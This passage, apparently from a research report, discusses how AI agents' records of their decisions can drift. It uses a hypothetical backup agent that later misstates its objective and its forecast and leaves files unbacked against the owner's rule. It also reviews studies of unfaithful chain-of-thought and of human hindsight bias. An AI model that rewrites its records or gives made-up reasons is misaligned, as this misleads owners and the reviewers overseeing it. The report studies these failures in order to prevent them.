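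If an agent writes the record late, a reader cannot tell whether it is an honest account or a rationalization, even when it is accurate. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) makes this argument and compares it with American administrative law, where courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. An agent's memory could follow a similar rule. If the backup agent thinks of a better argument in June, it can record the argument under June, but not as one of its reasons in March.

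Bui tested the effect of timing directly. In his method, before an agent reads the user's reply, it writes down its main claims, its confidence in each, the evidence and the options it rejected. It also receives a rule for using the record, which is to keep well-supported work if a complaint is vague and to check any specific fault the user reports. He gave five Gemini models 20 finished pieces of work, 15 sound and 5 flawed. A simulated user complained about every piece, mistakenly when the work was sound.

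| When the agent wrote the record | Sound work it spoiled | Flawed work it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| After reading the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Before reading the complaint | 12.0% | 92% |

The last two rows used the same record and the same rule, but writing the record afterwards brought less than a quarter of the improvement in the share of work that was sound at the end. According to Bui, agents that had read the complaint wrote weaker records that agreed with it. This bias was towards giving in rather than self-defence, and each test lasted for one exchange. The result still supports the first step, because the same questions produced a less useful record once the agent had read the complaint.

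The program should enforce this step, because agents may not follow it reliably. Bui's models often skipped the record on long tasks. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that holds back an action until the decision permitting it is safely in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

A record inside the working history is exposed to repeated compaction, even when the prompt has a heading for decisions, as in the one that *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces. *KVMem* (2026) puts the resulting loss in mathematical form. If *C*(*H*) is the summary of a history *H*, two different histories can have the same summary:

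*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂.

An agent's summarized memory can read "keep storage lean" whether or not the owner demanded that 90 days of files stay restorable, and the agent can't work out from those words whether she did. A store separate from the summary avoids this problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which a separate step extracted users' constraints and kept them fixed, which preserved most of them. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) likewise recommends separating an agent's active context from complete, lasting copies of its evidence.

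If the agent can edit old entries, it can change the March record to match the June summary, and the review will find no difference. A date inside the record offers little protection because, as Brandes points out, a timestamp is only another statement in the record. One of his automatic checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after its decision, but it cannot detect a false date. The storage service should therefore add the date itself and prevent the agent from overwriting anything. Stetsenko's proposal relies on Git, which lets users rewrite old commits, although a rewritten commit gets a new identifier.

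Stronger proof is possible when it is worth the trouble. For *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) computed a hash of the files containing his experiment's plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Before the main experiment began, he deposited the files publicly and had the hash timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain. This proves the plan existed by that date and has not changed since. A small company probably needs only a log that the agent cannot alter.

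Append-only storage has a drawback as an agent's everyday memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when facts reversed, append-only memories did worse than no memory, while revoking contradicted entries kept agents accurate. The backup agent should therefore work from its current instructions and open superseded records only for a review.

Retrieving a record may not be enough for an agent to correct its account. When Bui showed models their earlier records without the rule for using them, the models still treated any objection as an order to change their answer. Giving them the rule without the record also failed. A review therefore needs instructions about what to compare and what to do if the accounts differ. The agent should also write its current account before reading the original. Otherwise it can copy the old probability, and nobody will learn how far its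 account had drifted.

The wording of those instructions also matters. In Nakayashiki's experiment, models wrote lessons about 256 simulated tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. In some cases, the agent had sensibly used the more reliable tool, but it failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

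Instructing the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced this to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also let the model conclude that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%. A review should include both instructions. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and forbids its memory-writing model from using a later outcome to invent reasoning that was unavailable at the time.

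Nakayashiki also tested the reverse case, a poor choice that succeeds by luck, which is closer to the backup agent's. The lessons had almost no measurable effect on the next choice, about 0.2 percentage points. His models had access to each tool's success rate over hundreds of runs, which would expose a lucky success. The backup agent has only three quiet months as evidence, so it may be easier to mislead, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

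Without a log of objectives, a reviewer cannot tell whether an agent drifted from its instructions or followed a change to them. If the owner wrote in May that she no longer needed the 90-day rule, the June wording may be correct. The log also protects an agent from wrongly condemning its past decisions, a mistake Claude Sonnet 4.5 made in the trading simulation.

A program can enforce all these steps and still collect worthless entries. The template that Brandes studied accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were blank. He also examined 25 real explanations that online platforms gave for restricting content or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. That count is approximate because a language model graded the explanations and Brandes checked its grades. Even a detailed record may give reasons that did not drive the decision. Architects in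 *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reported using AI to generate decision records, but insisted on human judgment for the rationale.

### Scoring the backup agent's forecast

By 2 May nobody has needed a file from the excluded folders, and the program adds this to the log. On 15 June, before it can see the March record, the agent writes that its objective was to keep storage lean and that it had been about 85% sure nobody would need the files. The program then opens the March record, which gives a probability of 0.60.

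The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of the event, in this case that nobody would need an excluded file, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Account | Probability | Score if nobody needs a file | Score if somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of 3 March | 0.60 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
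| Account of 15 June | 0.85 | (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 | (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225 |

The false memory improves the score from 0.16 to 0.0225, about seven times closer to perfect, even though the agent is no better at forecasting.

In March the agent would have had no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance was 0.60, its expected score for saying 0.60 was:

0.60 × 0.16 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.24.

For saying 0.85 it was:

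0.60 × 0.0225 + 0.40 × 0.7225 = 0.3025.

The score is a fair test of a probability only if that probability was fixed before the outcome was known. A forecaster who doesn't yet know the outcome gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, but anyone who knows it can improve their score by moving the number towards the result.

A single score is weak evidence of ability, so reviewers average many. Suppose the agent makes ten forecasts of 0.60 and six of the events happen. Its average score is 0.24, and its confidence exactly matches how often the events happened. If it later remembers having said 0.85 for the six events that happened and 0.35 for the four that did not, the average improves to 0.0625. An owner who saw only the remembered numbers might let the agent make riskier decisions without asking her.

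A recorded probability can still be a poor forecast. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and lower is better. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, the Gemini models that Bui tested scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for confidence in their own answers. When the models listed their key claims and rechecked the weakest one, their scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.49, still worse than always answering 0.5. An agent's early forecasts may be just as poor, and its owner will need a reliable record of them to find out.

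The June account gets the objective wrong as well as the probability, saying that the goal was to keep storage lean. The objective field shows the change, because the owner's message says that every file from the past 90 days must stay restorable, and the log contains no later message from her removing this condition.

The agent should then run the test it set for itself in March by looking for recent files in the excluded folders. Suppose it finds 40 invoices that the accounting program saved there last week. Nobody has asked for them, so the forecast came true, but the agent has broken the owner's condition because the invoices have no backup. It should back them up, restore the 90-day rule to its notes and tell the owner.

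## Do written records correct people's hindsight and self-justification?

A written record can correct a false memory if someone reads it. A person who wrote "60%" in their notes can look up the number instead of relying on memory. But most of the relevant experiments tested whether people judge the past better if they write down reasons beforehand or think about other possible outcomes afterwards, rather than whether reading a record corrects their memory. Both methods can help, but neither is reliable. The best evidence on records that stay available for years comes from medical trials, where many researchers reported different aims from the ones they had publicly registered.

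These studies address whether a fixed record corrects a later account. They all concern people, and most of the experiments gave participants no decision of their own to defend, so they provide more evidence about hindsight than about self-justification.

### Trials of decision journals

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some people to keep a decision journal and then compared their later accounts or decisions with those of people who kept none.

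Popular advice is more confident than this evidence allows. The Week's *How your organization can improve decision-making* says that a journal "will reduce hindsight bias", and the Alliance for Decision Education promotes its template with an endorsement it attributes to Kahneman. An expert's endorsement is a good reason to test a practice, but it does not show that the practice works. Satisfied users' experience is also weak evidence, because people who keep a journal for years may have been unusually careful to begin with.

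Researchers could run such a trial. *Decision Advisor* (Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle, 2024) reports a randomized trial of a digital program meant to improve people's decisions, though the program is not a journal. A trial of journals would need at least three groups: people who write nothing, people who write entries but cannot reread them, and people who reread their entries before describing the decision. Without the second group, researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from writing the entry or rereading it.

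### Writing reasons beforehand

An experiment on general knowledge comes close to testing the middle group. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?*, asked 60 biology students for numerical answers to 88 questions, such as the length of a hundred-mark banknote. For half the questions, the students also had to write a short reason for their estimate, such as "as long as my purse".

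A week later the students tried to reproduce their original answers. By then they had seen all the correct ones, half of them straight after making their estimates and half just before the memory test. The researchers measured how far each remembered answer had moved towards the truth:

bias = 100 × (original answer − remembered answer) / (original answer − correct answer)

Suppose a student guessed that the banknote was 15 cm long, learned that it was 15.9 cm and later remembered having said 15.3 cm. The remembered guess has moved a third of the way toward the correct length, so the bias is 33%.

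The average bias was 12% when students had given no reason and 3% when they had. The researchers used each student's median because a few writing errors produced absurd values. The bias was highest, at 22%, when students had written no reason, had no special incentive to remember and saw the correct answer just before the test.

Some students could win an extra 25 marks for being among the three most accurate. This incentive had no significant effect overall, but it removed the extra bias that came from seeing the answer late, and it made a difference when students had written no reasons. People can apparently recover a weak memory if they try hard enough, but need less effort if they wrote down a reason. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a thesis that reviews possible remedies, therefore goes too far in citing the experiment as evidence that incentives do nothing.

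Hell and colleagues think that giving a reason strengthened the memory of the estimate, but they could not rule out the simpler explanation that students who had to write a reason spent longer on the question. Either way, the benefit came from what the students remembered. The study did not assess whether the reasons were good.

An AI agent would not get this benefit, because writing a careful reason in March does not change its weights. The reason can help in June only if the program loads the text. The drop from 12% to 3% is therefore not evidence that making an agent write reasons will protect it.

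Writing beforehand does not always help people. Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, had people read descriptions of psychology experiments. According to Hell and colleagues, half of them wrote down their thoughts, especially reasons why each result might occur. Two weeks later, all the participants judged how likely the results had been beforehand, some knowing the actual results and some not. Those who had written notes showed no less hindsight bias than those who had not.

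The students in Constance had to recall a number they had written, whereas the people in Davies's experiment had to judge how likely a result would have seemed to them. A reason such as "as long as my purse" can help someone recall a number, but notes about a complicated experiment may not help them recall a particular probability, especially if they never stated one. This favours putting a number in the forecast field of a decision-time record, though neither study compared records with and without a number.

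Davies concluded that efforts to reduce hindsight bias should focus on what people do after they learn the outcome. In the hindsight chapter of *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1994), Poulton is more favourable to reasons given early, but says that asking people for a reason at recall, or warning them that they will have to give one, can also work.

### Considering other outcomes afterwards

The best-supported remedy is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) used descriptions of scientific studies with two possible results, such as a chemical strengthening or weakening a hurricane. People who know the first result of such a study tend to think that result was always likely. Having to explain the opposite result reduced this bias but did not remove it.

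Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, tested whether giving reasons for each possible diagnosis reduces hindsight bias among 194 neuropsychologists. Some read a patient's case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses, including alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease. Others read the same history but were also told that a particular diagnosis was correct, and had to estimate the probabilities as if they did not know. Some participants also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Roese and Vohs note that this reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

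The specialists in the hindsight groups gave their reasons after they knew the answer. The experiment therefore supports instructing reviewers to give such reasons during the later review, which could help even without a written record. A record might make this easier by supplying reasons the reviewer would otherwise have to invent, but the experiment did not test this.

People have to produce the alternatives themselves. Gordon cites a study by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) in which telling people to consider other outcomes, without requiring them to list any, had no effect. She also describes an experiment in which the technique failed with professional judges who were evaluating auditors. Explaining the bias to people, warning them about it and having them decide in groups have generally failed too.

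A list of alternatives can also be too long. In experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), people listed either a few or many ways an event could have ended differently. Listing a few reduced hindsight bias, while listing many increased it. Studies like these usually compare two explanations with ten. Most people can easily think of two, but they are struggling by the seventh or eighth, and they take the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have ended any other way.

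The reverse happened when people explained the outcome that had occurred. Ten explanations made it seem less predictable than two did, even though ten contain more supporting information. Roese and Vohs add that both effects disappeared when researchers led people to blame their difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. So the feeling of difficulty seems to matter more than the explanations themselves. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives.

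This advice has to be adapted for the rejected-alternatives field of a decision-time record, because the field lists other things the agent could have done, while the experiments asked about other things that could have happened. The backup agent's record includes a rejected option, moving older backups to cheaper storage, but omits what might go wrong if the agent dropped the backups. A reviewer in June, after three quiet months, would benefit from a sentence such as "The accounting program may save invoices here, and someone may need one in April". The record should therefore include two or three serious options and one or two plausible ways the chosen option's outcome could differ from the forecast.

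An agent can produce ten alternatives in seconds, but most will probably be poor. A human reviewer who reads eight weak options may conclude that the choice was obvious, which is another reason to keep the list short. The effect on reviewers is a guess, since the people in the experiments wrote their own lists. Nobody knows whether a model reading a long list would react the same way, because it may have no feeling of difficulty to misinterpret.

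The kind of alternative also matters. Roese and Vohs describe studies in which imagining how things could have gone differently made hindsight bias worse, because it gave people a satisfying explanation. "If she had trained harder, she would have won" makes the defeat seem inevitable for someone who trained so little. If files did go missing, "we would have been fine if we had checked for active programs" could have the same effect. That thought may be a good lesson for the next decision, but it does not help anyone judge how likely the loss looked in March.

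An instruction that helps people may not help a model. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, prompts to consider counterfactuals usually made choice-supportive bias worse, so developers should test a review prompt before relying on it.

### Recovering the earlier view without a record

People would have less need for a record if they could ignore the outcome. Most experiments suggest that they can't, but one study found that they could, at least for a few minutes. In that study, some people judged a case with the outcome in front of them and then judged it again without the outcome, which reversed the usual order.

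Ninety people took part online. Each read two of four short scenarios taken from Slovic and Fischhoff and estimated the probability of two possible outcomes for each. For one scenario, they first answered without knowing the outcome, then learned it and answered again as if they did not know it. For the other, they first answered with the outcome on the screen, also as if they did not know it, and then answered again with the outcome removed. About two weeks later, 64 of them judged the scenarios a third time, without the outcome on the screen. The table gives the average probability for the outcome that participants were told had happened.

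| Order of the first two judgments | First judgment | Second judgment | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the outcome, then with it | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| With the outcome, then without it | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

When the outcome disappeared from the screen, the average answer returned to what people had said when they did not know the outcome. Participants could still remember it, so knowing the outcome had not prevented an unbiased answer.

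That is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks. The two probabilities had to add up to 100%, so someone with no opinion would probably answer 50%. The averages without the outcome were both very close to 50%, so people may have returned to a neutral answer without recovering any earlier view of the case. The researchers had also explained hindsight bias to everyone at the start, which may have suggested how the two answers should differ. A scenario that people would normally judge at 20% or 80% would be a better test.

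Two weeks later, people's judgments mostly stayed close to their last answers. Those who had last answered with the outcome on the screen were still at 63%, about nine points above those who had last answered without it. But the second group's judgments had risen from 49.2% to 54.2% and were no longer reliably different from their first, biased answers.

Participants were poor judges of their own bias. Their ratings of whether an answer resembled foresight or hindsight did not depend on which kind of judgment they had just made. At the follow-up, estimates were highest when people claimed to remember their earlier answers exactly. Their confidence did not show that their memories were free of hindsight, and an agent's claim to remember its reasons clearly deserves no more trust than theirs.

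If agents behave similarly, the last account they store will matter most. A review that corrects the backup agent's account but leaves "keep storage lean" in the agent's notes may have little effect by September. The program should therefore also put the corrected account in the working notes.

Correcting one account may not make the next one more accurate, either. Gordon describes two experiments in which people tried to reconstruct earlier estimates, their own or those of people who did not know the outcome. Showing them the real estimates did not reduce hindsight bias when they later did more tasks of the same kind. An agent's program should therefore open the original record at every review, even if the agent did well last time.

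Another way to recover the earlier view is to give the original evidence to someone who does not know what happened. Gordon heard about one such exercise from colleagues who had served in Israeli military intelligence. Trainees receive disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 and estimate the likelihood of war. Many Israelis regard the failure to foresee that attack as a gross intelligence failure, yet year after year the trainees also fail to predict it. This is an anecdote without published numbers, but it shows how keeping the original evidence lets other people judge what was reasonable to believe at the time, which they could not do from a record of the analysts' forecast alone.

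Saving more evidence does not by itself prevent hindsight bias if the reviewer knows the outcome. Gordon cites an experiment by Pennington (1981) in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a shorter one, perhaps because it gave people more material for a story that led to the known outcome.

### When medical researchers had to register their plans

Medicine has tried fixed records on a much larger scale. In preregistration, researchers record what they will measure, and often how they will analyse it, before they know the results. The United States opened a public register of medical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register a new trial before enrolling the first patient.

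The most important entry is the primary outcome, the measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other things. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability of at least one apparent success is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

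Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the data can therefore report success for a useless drug about two-thirds of the time. They may sincerely believe that the successful measure was the important one all along.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had registered their trials, only 2 did. Many of the later trials found a benefit on another measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result before registration.

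Because this compares two periods, registration may not explain all of the drop from 57% to 8%. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit, and reporting standards had changed in other ways. But the drop is what we would expect if a fixed record stopped researchers from choosing their aim afterwards.

Registration does not always stop researchers from changing a trial's primary outcome. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials. Only 147 had been registered before the trial ended with a clearly stated primary outcome. In 46 of those (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The team could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant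 result.

In those 19 cases, the stated aim moved towards whatever had worked, as it would with rationalization drift. The motives are unclear. Some researchers may have switched outcomes deliberately to get a better publication, while others may have forgotten their original plan or had a good scientific reason to change it. A legitimate change needs a date and an explanation so that readers can judge it.

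In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks, comparing each paper with its registry entry or earlier protocol. They found discrepancies serious enough to need a correction in 58 of 67 trials. On average, a paper added about five outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, but only 23 were published. Some editors disputed the team's criticisms, so not all 58 cases are settled examples of misconduct.

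In these trials, anyone who looked could usually find the earlier plan, and the journals had endorsed rules on reporting outcomes. The records did not prevent undisclosed changes because authors could publish without anyone comparing their papers with the plans. Outsiders who did compare them could not compel a correction.

An agent's program can do better with little extra work by comparing the objective with the log whenever the agent saves a new summary and rejecting any change the owner did not authorize. In the backup example, this check would have rejected "keep storage lean" on 10 June, three months before the agent used it to justify deleting more backups.

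## Is the reason written at the moment of decision the real reason?

Checking an agent's June account against its March record helps only if the March record is more reliable. Writing early removes one source of error, because the agent does not yet know the outcome. But it does not help the agent know why it is making the choice. If an agent cannot observe the causes of its own decisions, the reason it writes in March is also a guess, and an append-only log only prevents later changes to that guess. The log could even mislead reviewers, who will tend to believe an explanation dated before the act.

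This objection challenges one premise of the argument for decision-time records, that an early account is more accurate than a late one. Evidence from both people and language models supports the objection.

### What people know about their own reasons

The swapped-photograph experiment tricked people into explaining choices they had never made, but people also give wrong reasons for their real choices without being tricked. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

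In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning such pairs raised how often students gave the target words, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

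Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people explain a choice, they often work out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, without consulting any memory of how they made it. In one test, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a descriptive passage, and rated the extract's emotional impact. The passage made no detectable difference to the ratings, but most students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students whose extract lacked the passage predicted almost the same effect as the first group reported, so feeling the impact had apparently taught the first group nothing about its cause.

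On this theory, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is plausible. A language model's training text includes many plausible reasons for cutting storage costs, so the model could write a convincing entry on 3 March regardless of what caused its choice.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the position of the stockings may have been only one of several causes, so people could have been right that something else mattered more. They also acknowledge that others may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly, and that the questions came seconds or minutes after the choice. They write that someone would have to interrupt the process as it happened to show that people can never report their reasons accurately. A decision-time record comes closer to such an interruption, so experiments that measure people's judgments during a decision are more relevant to it.

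### Leaning before choosing

Those experiments show that people's judgments can become biased before they decide. Once people begin to favour an option, they interpret new information as supporting it, which psychologists call predecisional distortion. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews two ways of measuring this distortion.

The psychologist J. Edward Russo and his colleagues show people one item of information at a time. After each item, people say which option it supports and which option they currently prefer. The researchers usually compare these ratings with those of a control group who judge the same items without forming a preference. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (Russo, 2018) gives the example of potential investors in a resort hotel. Those leaning towards investing interpreted the next fact as more favourable to the hotel, and those leaning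 against investing interpreted it as less favourable.

Probability theory requires people to judge new evidence separately from their existing opinion:

new odds = old odds × strength of the new evidence

Suppose an investor puts the odds of success at 2 to 1 and then reads a neutral fact, which has a strength of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. If optimism makes the fact seem to have a strength of 1.5, the odds rise to 3 to 1. A second neutral fact, distorted by the same amount, raises them to 4.5 to 1. The investor can now cite both facts as support, even though both were neutral.

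*The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) reports more distortion before a decision than after it, and attributes the later distortion to dissonance reduction. This is a problem for the simplest argument for early records, because if most of the bias has already occurred by the time someone chooses, a record written just before the act will include it.

*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) uses the second method, in which people rate the same considerations before, during and after a decision. First, 80 students rated job features, such as a short commute or a high salary, before they knew of any job offers. They then read about jobs at two companies. The researchers told them to delay their decision because one of the companies might be sold, and had them rate the features again while they waited.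 The students then chose a job and rated the features a third time. The researchers excluded four students who chose a different job from the one they had said they were leaning toward.

In the table, a higher score means that a student's ratings favour what Splendor offers.

| Final choice | Before the offers | While waiting to choose | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
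| Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Among students who chose Bonnie's Best, three-quarters of the total shift came before the final choice. The changes among those who chose Splendor were too small to be reliable.

These figures may exaggerate the shift, because sorting students by the job they eventually chose creates the same statistical problem as in the older free-choice experiments. The team's first experiment was less exposed to this problem because the researchers randomly gave one job a better location, which largely determined what students chose. Ratings of the other features still moved towards the chosen job.

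Experiments that randomly assign the order of information provide stronger evidence, because existing tastes cannot explain the resulting differences in choice. DeKay reports that showing people the same facts in a different order typically changes the percentage choosing an option by 20 to 30 points. People form a favourite from the early facts and interpret the later ones to suit it.

A difficult decision can seem easy by the time it is made. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to judge a libel case with six arguments on each side. Among the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for the company and 22 for the investor it was suing, so the case was close. Yet three-quarters of them gave their verdict one of the top two confidence ratings. Their views of the individual arguments had shifted to fit the verdict,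 and so had their memories of what they first thought. A student who recorded their reasons at that point could honestly have written that most of the arguments favoured one side.

People do not seem to notice this happening. Russo reports that when researchers explained the bias to participants and asked how much it had affected the decision they had just made, their estimates had essentially no correlation with the actual amount. Paying people to be accurate made the distortion worse. Warnings may not prevent it either. According to a press release on Newswise, Carlson and Russo showed mock jurors an official video telling them not to reach hasty conclusions, and 75% of the students among them still distorted some evidence to fit the verdict they were leaning towards.

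### When to write the record

Carlson and Pearo (2004) had people evaluate pieces of information before these came up in any decision. Russo reports that the distortion fell almost to zero when the same information later appeared in a choice.

This suggests starting a decision-time record before the agent compares its options. The backup agent could write a first entry before it knows that one option saves 22% and another 12%. This entry would contain the owner's message, how serious losing a recent file would be, and what evidence would show that a folder was safe to exclude. Just before acting, the agent would write a second entry with the options, its choice and its forecast. If the agent rates the loss of a recent file as less serious in the second entry, a reviewer can ask what it learned in between.

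The agent should also finish gathering evidence before it chooses. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of consumers that found no tendency to look for information supporting a favourite before the choice, though the usual bias appeared afterwards. If agents behave the same way, an agent's log of its searches before choosing will be more balanced than its evaluation of what it found.

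Filling in more fields along the way is unlikely to remove the distortion by itself. In a 223-person experiment reported in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, leaving out the questions about people's progress made no significant difference to their final choices. But a template with separate questions about each option may produce different reasons from one with a single question about which option is better. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016), 50 British family doctors thought aloud while comparing two diagnoses. Some rated each symptom on a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other, while others rated its support for each diagnosis separately. The two groups differed in how much they spoke against the diagnosis they considered less likely.

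An agent's program can have the model assess each piece of evidence in a separate call, without showing it the other evidence or the currently favoured option. This is difficult to do with people. No study described here tested this method on an agent, and the model might still guess which option the evidence was about.

### Does a model's written reasoning reflect what determined its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent would probably use this text to fill in its record. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

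A common test is to put a hint in the question, such as "the answer is C", and see whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models usually chose the suggested answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, their reasoning read as if they had reached the answer independently. An agent might adopt a plan from a web page it happened to open, then record only the plan's expected savings as its reason.

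A reader often cannot tell from the text whether a written reason is the real one. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the trace showed that the model had made up plausible steps to support an answer it had already received. Its written reasoning gave no sign of this. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an ordinary model trained to work out its answers and another trained on the same reasoning texts to justify answers given to it in advance. The same text can therefore be either a derivation or a justification.

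Researchers can also look for a decision in the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out a method for yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the activations just before the model starts to reason, then calculate one average for the training questions it goes on to answer "yes" and another for those it answers "no". The difference between these averages gives a direction:

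direction = average for "yes" − average for "no"

For a new question, they measure how closely the activations point in that direction. If this measurement reliably separates future "yes" answers from future "no" answers, the activations already contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied a similar idea to an agent's choice of whether to use a tool. They could predict this choice with very high confidence from activations before the model began its reply, in some cases before it produced any reasoning. When they changed the activations to push the model towards the opposite choice, between 7% and 79% of decisions reversed, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the written reasoning often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

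Being able to predict a choice does not prove that the model has finished deciding. Someone who knows a colleague well can guess their lunch order before the colleague opens the menu. Changing the activations is better evidence, because it shows that the early state helps cause the choice. But the low end of the range, 7%, means that these changes usually failed for some models and tasks.

A model's answer seems to depend more on its written reasoning when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model could not perform well without it. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem requires heavy computation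 or when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. The backup agent's calculation of a 22% saving might therefore be a better guide to what it did than its explanation of why 22% was worth the risk.

Stated reasons may be less reliable when a decision is close. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), whose tests included Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, found that the step from reasoning to final answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of the answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and sets of questions. Faithfulness was not consistently linked to whether the answer was correct, so a good result would not show that the stated reason was real. These findings do not necessarily conflict with those on difficult problems, since a model can be certain of its answer after a long calculation and unsure about a simple choice between two options.

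All these figures depend on how researchers define faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some tests alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, while others remove the knowledge behind a step from the model. The two kinds give related but different results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are also old models, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

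### When there was no earlier choice to report

Sometimes a model asked about its earlier decision had not made one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an experiment with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The researcher showed each model a list of ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which option it had chosen.

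Their answers were spread across the ten options. But the text before the question was the same in every run, and a model with fixed weights is in the same state whenever it receives the same text. It therefore could not have secretly chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another before the question. The difference appeared only when the model picked the words of its answer, which it does partly at random.

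Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later explanation of it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed. He compared the secret game with versions in which the context did contain a choice.

| What the context contained before the question | What the models answered |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly | Answers spread across all ten options |
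| A sentence stating that the secret choice was option 8 | About 99.9% of the probability went to option 8 |
| A choice the model had already produced at random | The later answer favoured that choice in about 99% of cases |

Each option also had a two-digit value. When Shkolnikov stated the secret choice in the context and later asked for its value, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases.

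He then asked the models why they had chosen their option. Their explanations matched whichever choice they had produced, although no reason for it had existed beforehand. In another version, the context stated both the choice and a reason, that option 8 was even-numbered, and the models gave that reason. The paper does not give figures for the explanations.

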